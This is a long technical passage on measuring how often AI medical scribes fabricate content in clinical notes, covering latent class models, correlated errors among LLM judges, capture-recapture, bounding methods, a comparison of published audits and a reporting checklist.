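Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain a fabrication and the other 900 don't. Of those 900, 100 use a drug's generic name where the patient used the brand name. Two language models act as judges, and neither has a good list of brand names. Each flags 90% of the fabricated notes, 90% of the generic-name notes and 2% of the remaining 800. A clinician flags 80% of the fabricated notes and 5% of the other 900, regardless of which drug names they use.

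A latent class model with independent errors fits the resulting counts exactly, but with the wrong answer:

| | Truth | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | 10% | 20% |
| Each judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Each judge's specificity | 88% | 98% |
| Clinician's sensitivity | 80% | 42.5% |
| Clinician's specificity | 95% | 95% |

The latent class model cannot represent false alarms that the two judges share, so when both flag a note that the clinician clears, it attributes the disagreement to the clinician missing a fabrication. There are about 93 such notes. The model estimates a 99.7% chance that each contains a fabrication, but only 17% of them do. The share of notes the clinician flagged, 12.5%, is much closer to the true fabrication rate than the model's estimate.

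Language models share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted answers. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.206. By the formula for notes from the same clinician, they are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges.

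Stronger judges made fewer errors but were more likely to make the same ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier models from different providers had about the same error correlation as models from one provider, so choosing judges from different companies helped little.

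*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to checking a note. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, their nine votes provided about as much information as two independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

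Kohli also tested whether other ways of combining the votes would help. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent judges would have achieved, and neither Dawid–Skene nor weighted voting closed more than 11% of that gap. However, Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings.

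People and models can also make the same errors, for example when they all work from the same faulty transcript. A latent class model would then treat their agreement as evidence that the claim is correct.

### What the critics found

Margaret Pepe and Holly Janes tested the method in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (2005), using results from three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true condition was on record. The latent class model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing; the true figure was 42%. For the 207 subjects who failed all three tests, it estimated a 99% chance of impairment, but only 63% of them were impaired. For those who passed all three, it estimated a chance below 1%, but 23% were impaired.

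The tests tended to make the same mistakes, so the model also overestimated their sensitivities, at 84%, 76% and 90%, compared with true values of 66%, 63% and 75%.

Pepe and Janes could detect the dependence only because they had the true diagnoses. With three tests, estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven counts, leaving none to check the independence assumption. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

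With a fourth checker, there are six more independent counts than unknowns in the simple model. This can be enough to show that the model fits badly, but usually not why. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong kind of dependence between tests also biases the estimates, and that with few tests a wrong model may fit as well as the right one.

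Even the right kind of model can give a badly wrong estimate in a small sample. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated studies of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, with 250 people and five imperfect tests. In one set of simulations, some people's infections were easier for every test to detect, much as some fabrications are easier for every reviewer to notice. The true prevalence was 8%, but a model that allowed for this pattern could still give estimates from 12.3% to 37.5%, depending on the simulated sample. The competing models often agreed in these simulations, so their agreement did not show that they were right.

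### Ways to repair the model

One reply to the critics is to add terms to the model for errors that two judges are likely to share, one for how often they miss the same fabrications and another for how often they raise the same false alarms. But each term is a new unknown, and adding both for every pair of four checkers brings the total to 21 unknowns, with only 15 counts to estimate them from. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) describes this problem and proposes an algorithm that limits the number of terms.

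The terms work best when researchers know which pairs of tests need them. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated several patterns of dependence between tests. Models with terms for the correct pairs did substantially better than models that assumed independence, though their performance varied. When the researchers included terms for every pair and used a statistical penalty to shrink unneeded ones towards zero, the results were reasonable for simple patterns, but the calculations often failed to converge for complex ones.

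Medical researchers can sometimes use biology to choose the pairs, because two blood tests that detect the same antibodies will probably fail together. It is harder to guess which language models will fail together. Hossain and colleagues expected judges from the same model family to share more errors than judges from different families. Judges from the same family did share more errors in one dataset, but they shared fewer in another.

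Researchers can also supply prior information, such as a plausible range for each checker's sensitivity. In the brand-name example, planted fabrications would show that the clinician catches about 80%. The model's estimate of 42.5% is incompatible with that, which would show that something is wrong with the model. But a guessed prior can determine the answer when the data contain too little information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to only two language models, too few to determine the answer from their votes alone. Its results therefore depend heavily on the 400 human labels used to start the calculation and on a prior assumption that the models were usually right.

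The most convincing remedy is a small set of trusted labels. According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found in a later paper that knowing the truth for even a small percentage of cases made the error estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. In the schistosomiasis simulations, knowing the true diagnosis for a random 20% of people greatly improved the estimates, although estimated sensitivity could still be off by as much as 10 percentage points in the smaller samples. For a study of about 250 people, Koukounari and colleagues recommend getting the true diagnosis for at least 20% of them, and preferably half.

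For AI notes, the trusted sample has to include notes that all the checkers agree on, because shared errors appear there. In the brand-name example, someone who carefully read 200 random notes would find about 20 with a fabrication, while the latent class model predicts 40.

Once researchers have such a sample, they can estimate the rate from it directly and use the judges' labels to make the estimate more precise, as prediction-powered inference does. This is safer than estimating the rate with a latent class model, which is still useful for deciding which notes to read first and for spotting a reviewer whose labels differ from everyone else's. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) similarly contrasts methods that infer judges' reliability from their disagreements with its own method, which calibrates the judges using a limited number of labels.

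### Counting what both reviewers missed

Two reviewers can also estimate how many fabrications they both missed by using capture-recapture, a method for estimating fish populations. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

In the two-reviewer table, the second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 claims, which suggests a sensitivity of 50%. If the second reviewer's 20 flags are half of all fabrications, there are 40:

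total = (20 × 20) / 10 = 40

Together the reviewers found 30 different claims, so they missed about 10. Even if chance were the only source of error, the total could be anywhere from 30 to about 52.

This formula is the latent class solution when there are no false alarms. False alarms make its estimate too high, because reviewers rarely make the same random slip, so a false alarm usually raises one reviewer's count without adding to the overlap. In the earlier adjudication of these claims, only 11 of the 20 disputed flags were fabrications. If 5 of the 11 came from one reviewer and 6 from the other, the calculation becomes 15 × 16 / 10 = 24, and the estimated number missed by both falls from 10 to 3. Adjudicators should therefore confirm the flags before anyone applies the formula.

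The formula also fails if some fabrications are easy for everyone to spot. Suppose there are 80 fabrications, 8 glaring and 72 subtle. Both reviewers catch all 8 glaring ones, and each catches one in six of the subtle ones, independently of the other. Each finds 8 + 12 = 20, with 8 + 2 = 10 in common. The formula again gives 40, which would mean the reviewers missed 10 fabrications, but they actually missed 50.

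If reviewers have different strengths, the estimate will be too high rather than too low. For example, a pharmacist who notices wrong drugs and a physician who notices invented examinations will find few of the same fabrications. Estimating separately for each kind of fabrication reduces both problems but leaves few claims in each group. Rechecking a random sample of the claims that both reviewers cleared avoids the assumption that reviewers find fabrications independently, provided the person rechecking can recognise subtle fabrications.

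### Reporting a range

Researchers who can't pin down a checker's error rates can still say what rates are compatible with plausible limits on them. Suppose a checker flags 25% of notes, its sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.90, and its specificity is between 0.80 and 0.95. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction at the four extremes gives:

| | Specificity 0.80 | Specificity 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity 0.70** | 10.0% | 30.8% |
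| **Sensitivity 0.90** | 7.1% | 23.5% |

If the limits are right, the true rate is between about 7% and 31%. If the 25% flagged rate comes from only 400 notes, sampling error widens that range to about 1% to 37%.

The table also shows that more work would help most on specificity. If tests with sound notes raised the lower limit for specificity from 0.80 to 0.90, the estimated fabrication rate would narrow to 19% to 31%. Narrowing sensitivity to between 0.78 and 0.82 would still leave a range of 8% to 27%.

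The range is only as reliable as the limits it is based on, so researchers should choose the limits before they see the result and say where each one comes from. The range is not a confidence interval, and there is no reason to favor its midpoint over the other values in it.

Researchers who fit latent class models can report a range in the same way. The FDA recommends giving results under several models and assumptions, because models that fit equally well can produce very different error rates. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) keeps every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their votes, including those in which their errors are correlated. This set can be very wide, but some conclusions hold for every evaluation in it. For example, if two reviewers disagree on 20 claims, one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has made 10 or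 more mistakes.

### Whether there is one truth to estimate

All these methods assume that each claim is either fabricated or sound. That is reasonable for "takes lisinopril" but less so for a clinical inference such as "likely peptic ulcer disease". Two experts can know exactly what happened in the visit and still disagree about whether the note may include that inference.

Pepe and Janes raise the same objection to latent class models in medicine. If doctors have not defined a disease, a test's accuracy for detecting it is not well defined either. The model still produces a figure, because it defines the truth as whatever best explains the checkers' agreement.

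If the 100 disputed notes in the brand-name example contained clinical inferences instead, the estimated fabrication rate would depend on which reviewers were chosen. Two strict reviewers, replacing the judges, might flag most of these inferences, while a lenient reviewer, replacing the clinician, might accept most of them. The latent class model would again give a fabrication rate of 20% and classify the lenient reviewer as poor. With two lenient reviewers and one strict one, it would give 10% for the same notes and attribute too many false alarms to the strict reviewer.

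More reviewers would make either figure more precise but wouldn't show which standard is right. Kohli cites earlier research showing that people disagree systematically about whether one sentence follows from another, so the disagreements don't disappear when more people vote.

For claims that a written rule can't settle, researchers can report the share of reviewers who would flag each one. In this example, a reader would learn most from seeing both rates, 10% if reasonable inferences are acceptable and 20% if they are not, because an average of 15% would describe neither standard.

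## Why published rates differ and how to read one

Published figures for how often AI scribes make things up include 1.47%, 11.5%, 31%, 45% and 70%. The 1.47% is a share of sentences, the 45% is a share of vendors, and the 70% includes notes whose only fault is an omission.

### Five more audits

The oldest of these audits, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), tested a general chatbot rather than a scribe. ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes for each of 14 simulated visits, using the transcripts and a one-line prompt. Two raters checked the 42 notes against a list of key facts. They found 23.6 errors per case, apparently averaged over its three notes. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors, additions 10.5% and incorrect facts 3.2%. That leaves about three additions or incorrect facts per note. For example, one note described a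 patient with heart failure as not complying with medication, which nobody had discussed.

The model is long out of date, but the test also showed that notes for the same visit can differ in which facts they get right. On average, only 53% of the listed facts were right in all three notes for a visit, and nearly 30% were right in just one or two. The result of a later audit with one note per visit therefore depends partly on chance variation between runs, as well as on the scribe.

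*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro et al., 2025) tested two commercial scribes using scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's. Two residents performed each script with each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents marked errors in the notes, and two researchers sorted the errors into types.

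Of the 44 notes, 31 (70%) contained at least one error. But of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions and 19 were irrelevant or misplaced text. The other 20 were additions and wrong details, the types closest to fabrications. Those 20 errors could have affected at most 20 notes, or 45%.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits from a laptop to five commercial scribes on a phone. They graded the notes against a list of key elements for each case. Fox and colleagues report that 26.3% of note elements in this study had errors and that 76.3% of the errors were omissions, so roughly 6% of elements had some other kind of error. Some of those were "partially correct", which can mean incomplete rather than invented.

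Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, evaluated the scribe sold by Suki, the company they worked for. Suki's software drafted notes for 97 real outpatient visits recorded in October 2024. For each visit, a physician who had not been there wrote another note from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians reviewed each note without knowing who or what had written it. The reviewers marked 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes as containing hallucinations.

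A provincial purchasing agency in Ontario tested scribes before approving them for clinics to buy. It sent the same two simulated recordings to every vendor, and medical professionals commented on the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews those comments for the 20 approved vendors. Nine vendors (45%) had notes with hallucinations, such as "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses. Twelve (60%) had notes with a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. A wrong drug is also a fabrication under the definition used here, so between 12 and 20 vendors produced at least one fabrication.

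If every product had the same chance of fabricating in each of its two notes, then 45% of vendors fabricating in at least one note would mean that about 26% of notes contained a fabrication, and 60% of vendors would mean about 37% of notes. But every vendor worked from the same two recordings, so one unclear drug name could account for most of the wrong drugs.

In the Ontario test, vendors generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight and only had to attest that they had not edited them. A vendor could therefore have run a recording several times and submitted the best note. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

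The table sets these audits beside five described earlier, for which it gives only the denominator and the result.

| Audit | Product or model | Visits | Reference record | Checker | Review standard | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 14 simulated | List of key facts based on the transcript | Two raters | Facts missing, wrong or added | Cases | 23.6 errors, about 3 of them not omissions |
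| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | 11 scripts from real visits | The reading the resident had just given | Residents | Residents' own judgment | Notes | 70% with any error, at most 45% with an addition or wrong detail |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five commercial scribes | 14 simulated | List of key elements | Graders with a rubric | Elements omitted, wrongly added or partially correct | Note elements | 26.3% with an error, about 6% not omissions |
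| Palm and colleagues | Suki | 97 real | Audio and transcript | Two clinicians per note | Hallucination present or absent | Notes | 31% of AI notes, 20% of physicians' notes |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 approved vendors | 2 simulated | The recordings | Medical professionals | Evaluators' own comments | Vendors | 45% with a hallucination, 60% with a wrong drug |
| Asgari and colleagues | | | | | | Sentences | 1.47% with a hallucination |
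| Vachhani and colleagues | | | | | | Claims | 35.2% under a literal rule, 9.1% with inference allowed |
| Taylor and colleagues | | | | | | Drafts | 11.5% with a hallucination |
| Fox and colleagues | | | | | | Notes | 31.3% with any verified failure |
| Bergman and colleagues | | | | | | AI notes | 24.4% with an error according to a model, 6.2% according to clinicians |

### Many rates from the same notes

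Most of this spread could come from a single set of notes. Suppose each note has 25 sentences, 1% of sentences contain a fabrication, and errors fall independently. Different studies of these notes could report any of the following:

| What the study counts | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Sentences with a serious fabrication | 0.4% |
| Sentences with any fabrication | 1% |
| Sentences that fail a literal standard | 3.9% |
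| Notes with a serious fabrication | 10% |
| Notes with a fabrication, according to a checker who misses half of them | 12% |
| Notes with any fabrication | 22% |
| Products with a fabrication in either of two test notes | 39% |
| Notes that fail a literal standard | 63% |

The literal standard here flags 3.9 times as many sentences, the ratio between the two checkers in the study by Vachhani and colleagues. The 44% share of fabrications that are serious comes from Asgari and colleagues.

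The scribe's behavior is the same in every row, but the rate rises from 1% to 63% when we count notes instead of sentences and require literal support. Real errors cluster, which would lower the rates per note, and the ratio of 3.9 might not hold for another vendor's notes.

### What each choice can explain

If a study publishes the number of errors in each note, readers can work out how the choice of denominator affects the rate. They can't do this for the other choices, so evidence of their effects has to come from studies that changed one choice and kept the rest the same.

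The best evidence of this kind is on the review standard, where an experiment by Fox and colleagues more than tripled the share of notes flagged by changing only the review instruction. Definitions also have a large effect. Excluding omissions and misplaced text reduces the 70% rate reported by Biro and colleagues to 45% or less.

Reviewers can also arrive at different rates for the same notes. Under the strict instruction, the rates from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 differed by a factor of about two. In Bergman and colleagues' simulation, the rates from the model and the clinicians differed by a factor of about four, though the clinicians may have applied different standards.

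The reported mix of errors also depends on the reviewer. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 reviewed the same list of candidate errors, omissions made up 22.3% of the errors Claude Opus 5 upheld and 33.9% of those GPT-5.5 upheld. In the human audits by Kernberg, Biro, Anderson and their colleagues, omissions range from 54% to 86% of errors. A finding such as "only a tenth of errors were additions" therefore depends on how hard the reviewers looked for omissions as well as on the errors the scribe made.

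Some of these differences shrink when the rates use the same denominator. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two studies had different reviewers, products and visits.

We have less evidence about how much the reference record changes the rate for AI notes. To measure this, researchers would need to check the same notes against two kinds of record, such as audio and video.

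Rates also depend on the product. In the test by Biro and colleagues, the two scribes made almost the same number of errors (66 and 61), and the same two researchers classified them. Yet omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), although the statistical test treats errors in the same note as independent.

The evidence that these two products differ in fabrications is much weaker. One had 7 additions and wrong details and the other had 13, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Differences between the residents' performances could also have contributed. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* avoided that problem in another simulation by recording each visit with two scribes at once.

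The apparent gap between products can depend on how strict the reviewers' instructions are. Under Fox and colleagues' strict instruction, the share of suspected errors that reviewers upheld was 4.5 times as large for one product as for another. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and two of the three products swapped ranks. So nobody can attribute a fixed part of the spread in rates to the product and the rest to the method.

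Even the most similar studies don't show why their rates differ. Taylor and colleagues and Palm and colleagues both asked clinicians about hallucinations in drafts from real visits in 2024. The clinicians reported them in 11.5% of notes in the first study and 31% in the second. Taylor and colleagues' physicians judged their own visits from memory, while Palm and colleagues' reviewers checked Suki's notes using recordings, so the two groups could have missed different fabrications and raised different false alarms. The products, specialties and exact questions also differed. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, and the published results can't separate their effects. Giving the same drafts to both kinds of reviewer would at least show how much the reviewer and the reference record contribute.

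Similar rates can be just as misleading. The 31% from Palm and colleagues and the 31.3% from Fox and colleagues don't confirm each other, because they measure different things. The first is the share of one company's notes in which clinicians saw a hallucination. The second includes omissions and comes from models that reviewed three products.

### Comparing AI notes with human notes

The 20% rate for physicians' notes is a reason not to blame the software for every flag behind the 31% rate for AI notes. The physicians wrote from recordings of visits they had not attended, so they could not have added examination findings they had observed but not spoken aloud. The flags on their notes must reflect slips, unsupported inferences, stock phrases or false alarms by the reviewers. The same reviewers could have raised false alarms about the AI notes.

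If the reviewers are equally accurate on both kinds of note, their false alarms largely cancel out of the comparison:

gap in flagged rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × gap in true rates

Suppose the reviewers' sensitivity is 0.80. With a specificity of 0.90, the true rates would be 30% for AI notes and 14% for physicians' notes. With a specificity of 0.80, they would be 18% and zero. The estimate for AI notes changes by 12 points, but the gap between the two kinds of note changes by only 2, from 16 to 18.

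The comparison also gives a lower bound on the AI rate. Even if every flag on a physician's note was false and the reviewers missed nothing, about 14% of the AI notes would contain a hallucination, before allowing for sampling error.

Comparing AI notes with physicians' notes doesn't work if different people check each kind. Suppose 20% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes contain a fabrication, and every checker has a sensitivity of 0.80. A checker with a specificity of 0.80 would flag 32% of notes, and one with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 20%. The measured rates could then differ by 12 points even though the true rates are the same, and that is a larger gap than the one Palm and colleagues found.

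The 11-point gap between the AI notes and the physicians' notes has other possible explanations. The reviewers rated the AI notes as more thorough and less succinct, and a longer note has more chances to contain an error. If the AI notes had about two-thirds more claims, the same fabrication rate per claim would put a fabrication in 20% of the physicians' notes and 31% of the AI notes. The reviewers may also have learned to recognise the AI's style.

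The gap may be less certain than the reported p-value of 0.01 suggests. A simple test gives about that value if it treats all 194 reviews of each kind of note as independent, but those reviews cover only 97 notes. With a sample size of 97 notes of each kind, the same test gives 0.08, though a test that paired the two notes from each visit could give a lower value.

AI notes can do better when the comparison is with notes from ordinary practice. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* compares AI notes with doctors' handwritten notes from 49 encounters at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa, using the same error categories for both. Moderate-to-severe hallucinations were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes. These doctors wrote while caring for patients, whereas the physicians in the Suki study worked from recordings. If the South African reviewers relied on the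 audio, they may also have counted real examination findings as hallucinations because the doctors didn't say them aloud. An AI scribe can therefore look better or worse than doctors depending on which doctors and working conditions researchers choose.

### Quality scores are not fabrication rates

The Veterans Health Administration's test of 11 AI scribes also had human notes for comparison, but its raters scored quality instead of counting errors. According to NEJM Clinician, the scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from the recording of each simulated visit. Six raters then scored every note, without knowing its source, on a modified PDQI-9 questionnaire with a maximum of 50 points. Federal Practitioner reports that in a case of low back pain, human notes averaged 43.8 points and AI notes 20.3.

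That is a very large difference in quality, but it can't be converted into a difference in fabrications. According to UW Medicine, the scribes did especially poorly on thoroughness, organization and usefulness. A note that leaves out half the visit would lose points on all three even if nothing in it was invented.

The Suki study shows how far quality scores and hallucination rates can diverge. Its AI notes averaged 4.20 out of 5 for quality and the physicians' notes 4.25, but reviewers marked hallucinations in about 1.5 times as many AI notes as physicians' notes. Overall, reviewers preferred the AI's note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%. Fierce Healthcare reports that researchers at Suki have since argued that the PDQI-9 fails to detect significant errors and omissions.

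### What public bodies ask for

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to ask suppliers how accurate their products are, including the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions". It says the evidence should include validation by likely users, such as clinicians. It also says organisations should set their own accuracy measures, keep auditing their notes and compare the results with what the supplier reported. Under the guidance, they should collect and analyse this data independently of the manufacturer.

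NHS England published the current version on 29 July 2026. Its letter to health service leaders the same day, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), adds that contracts should give organisations the right to monitor performance, including when a supplier updates its AI model.

These demands are useful, but the guidance doesn't define an error or specify a denominator, reference record or review standard, so two suppliers with identical products could honestly report rates of 1% and 63%. A place on the national supplier registry doesn't resolve this, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. NHS England is developing a consistent approach to evaluation.

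Local audits matter more because the UK regulator said in July 2026 that some products that only transcribe and summarise for a clinician's review are not medical devices. England's guidance had directed organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices, which is why the Auditor General of Ontario cited England as an example.

There is less evidence from the United States. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which provides research and audits to Congress, found few independent studies of accuracy in its review of the technology, *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026). It also warned that some products may not store recordings and transcripts, which limits what health care providers can check for themselves. GAO concluded that policymakers need more information about performance before they can decide how much oversight is appropriate. The one accuracy figure in its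 review, more than 95%, comes from a software developer and concerns billing codes rather than notes.

### A reporting checklist

The answers to the following questions give readers most of what they need to interpret a study's rate. The second column applies the questions to the 31% rate from Palm and colleagues.

| Question | Answer for the 31% |
|---|---|
| Which product and version wrote the notes, when, and are they drafts or signed notes? | Drafts by Suki's software, from visits in October 2024 |
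| How did the researchers choose the visits, and which did they exclude? | They screened 930 visits and used 97. They excluded visits with identifying details, visits not in English, recordings under a minute and recordings too poor to transcribe. |
| What counts as a fabrication, and what happens to inferences, wrong details and harmless errors? | Reviewers marked hallucination as present or absent, so the rate combines serious and trivial cases. |
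| What did the checkers compare the notes with, and how did they treat claims it could not confirm? | Audio, transcript and some information about the patient and clinician. The rating had no separate "unverifiable" category. |
| Who checked the notes, and how well did they agree? | Two clinicians per note. Their agreement score was 0.94, on a measure that doesn't allow for how rarely they marked a hallucination. |
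| How often do the checkers miss fabrications or raise false alarms? | The study had no planted fabrications to measure this. If the reviewers did better than chance, the 20% for physicians' notes suggests a false-alarm rate of at most about 20%. |
| What is the denominator, and how many errors did each note have? | Notes. One hallucination counts the same as ten. |
| How uncertain is the rate? | About 22% to 40%, treating the 97 notes as independent. Similarity between notes from the same clinician could widen this. |
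| Who stood to gain from the result? | The authors worked for Suki, but the result was unfavorable to its product. |

"31% of AI notes contain hallucinations" means, more narrowly, that clinicians marked a hallucination in 31% of the notes one company's AI drafted from usable English-language recordings from October 2024. They also marked one in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings.
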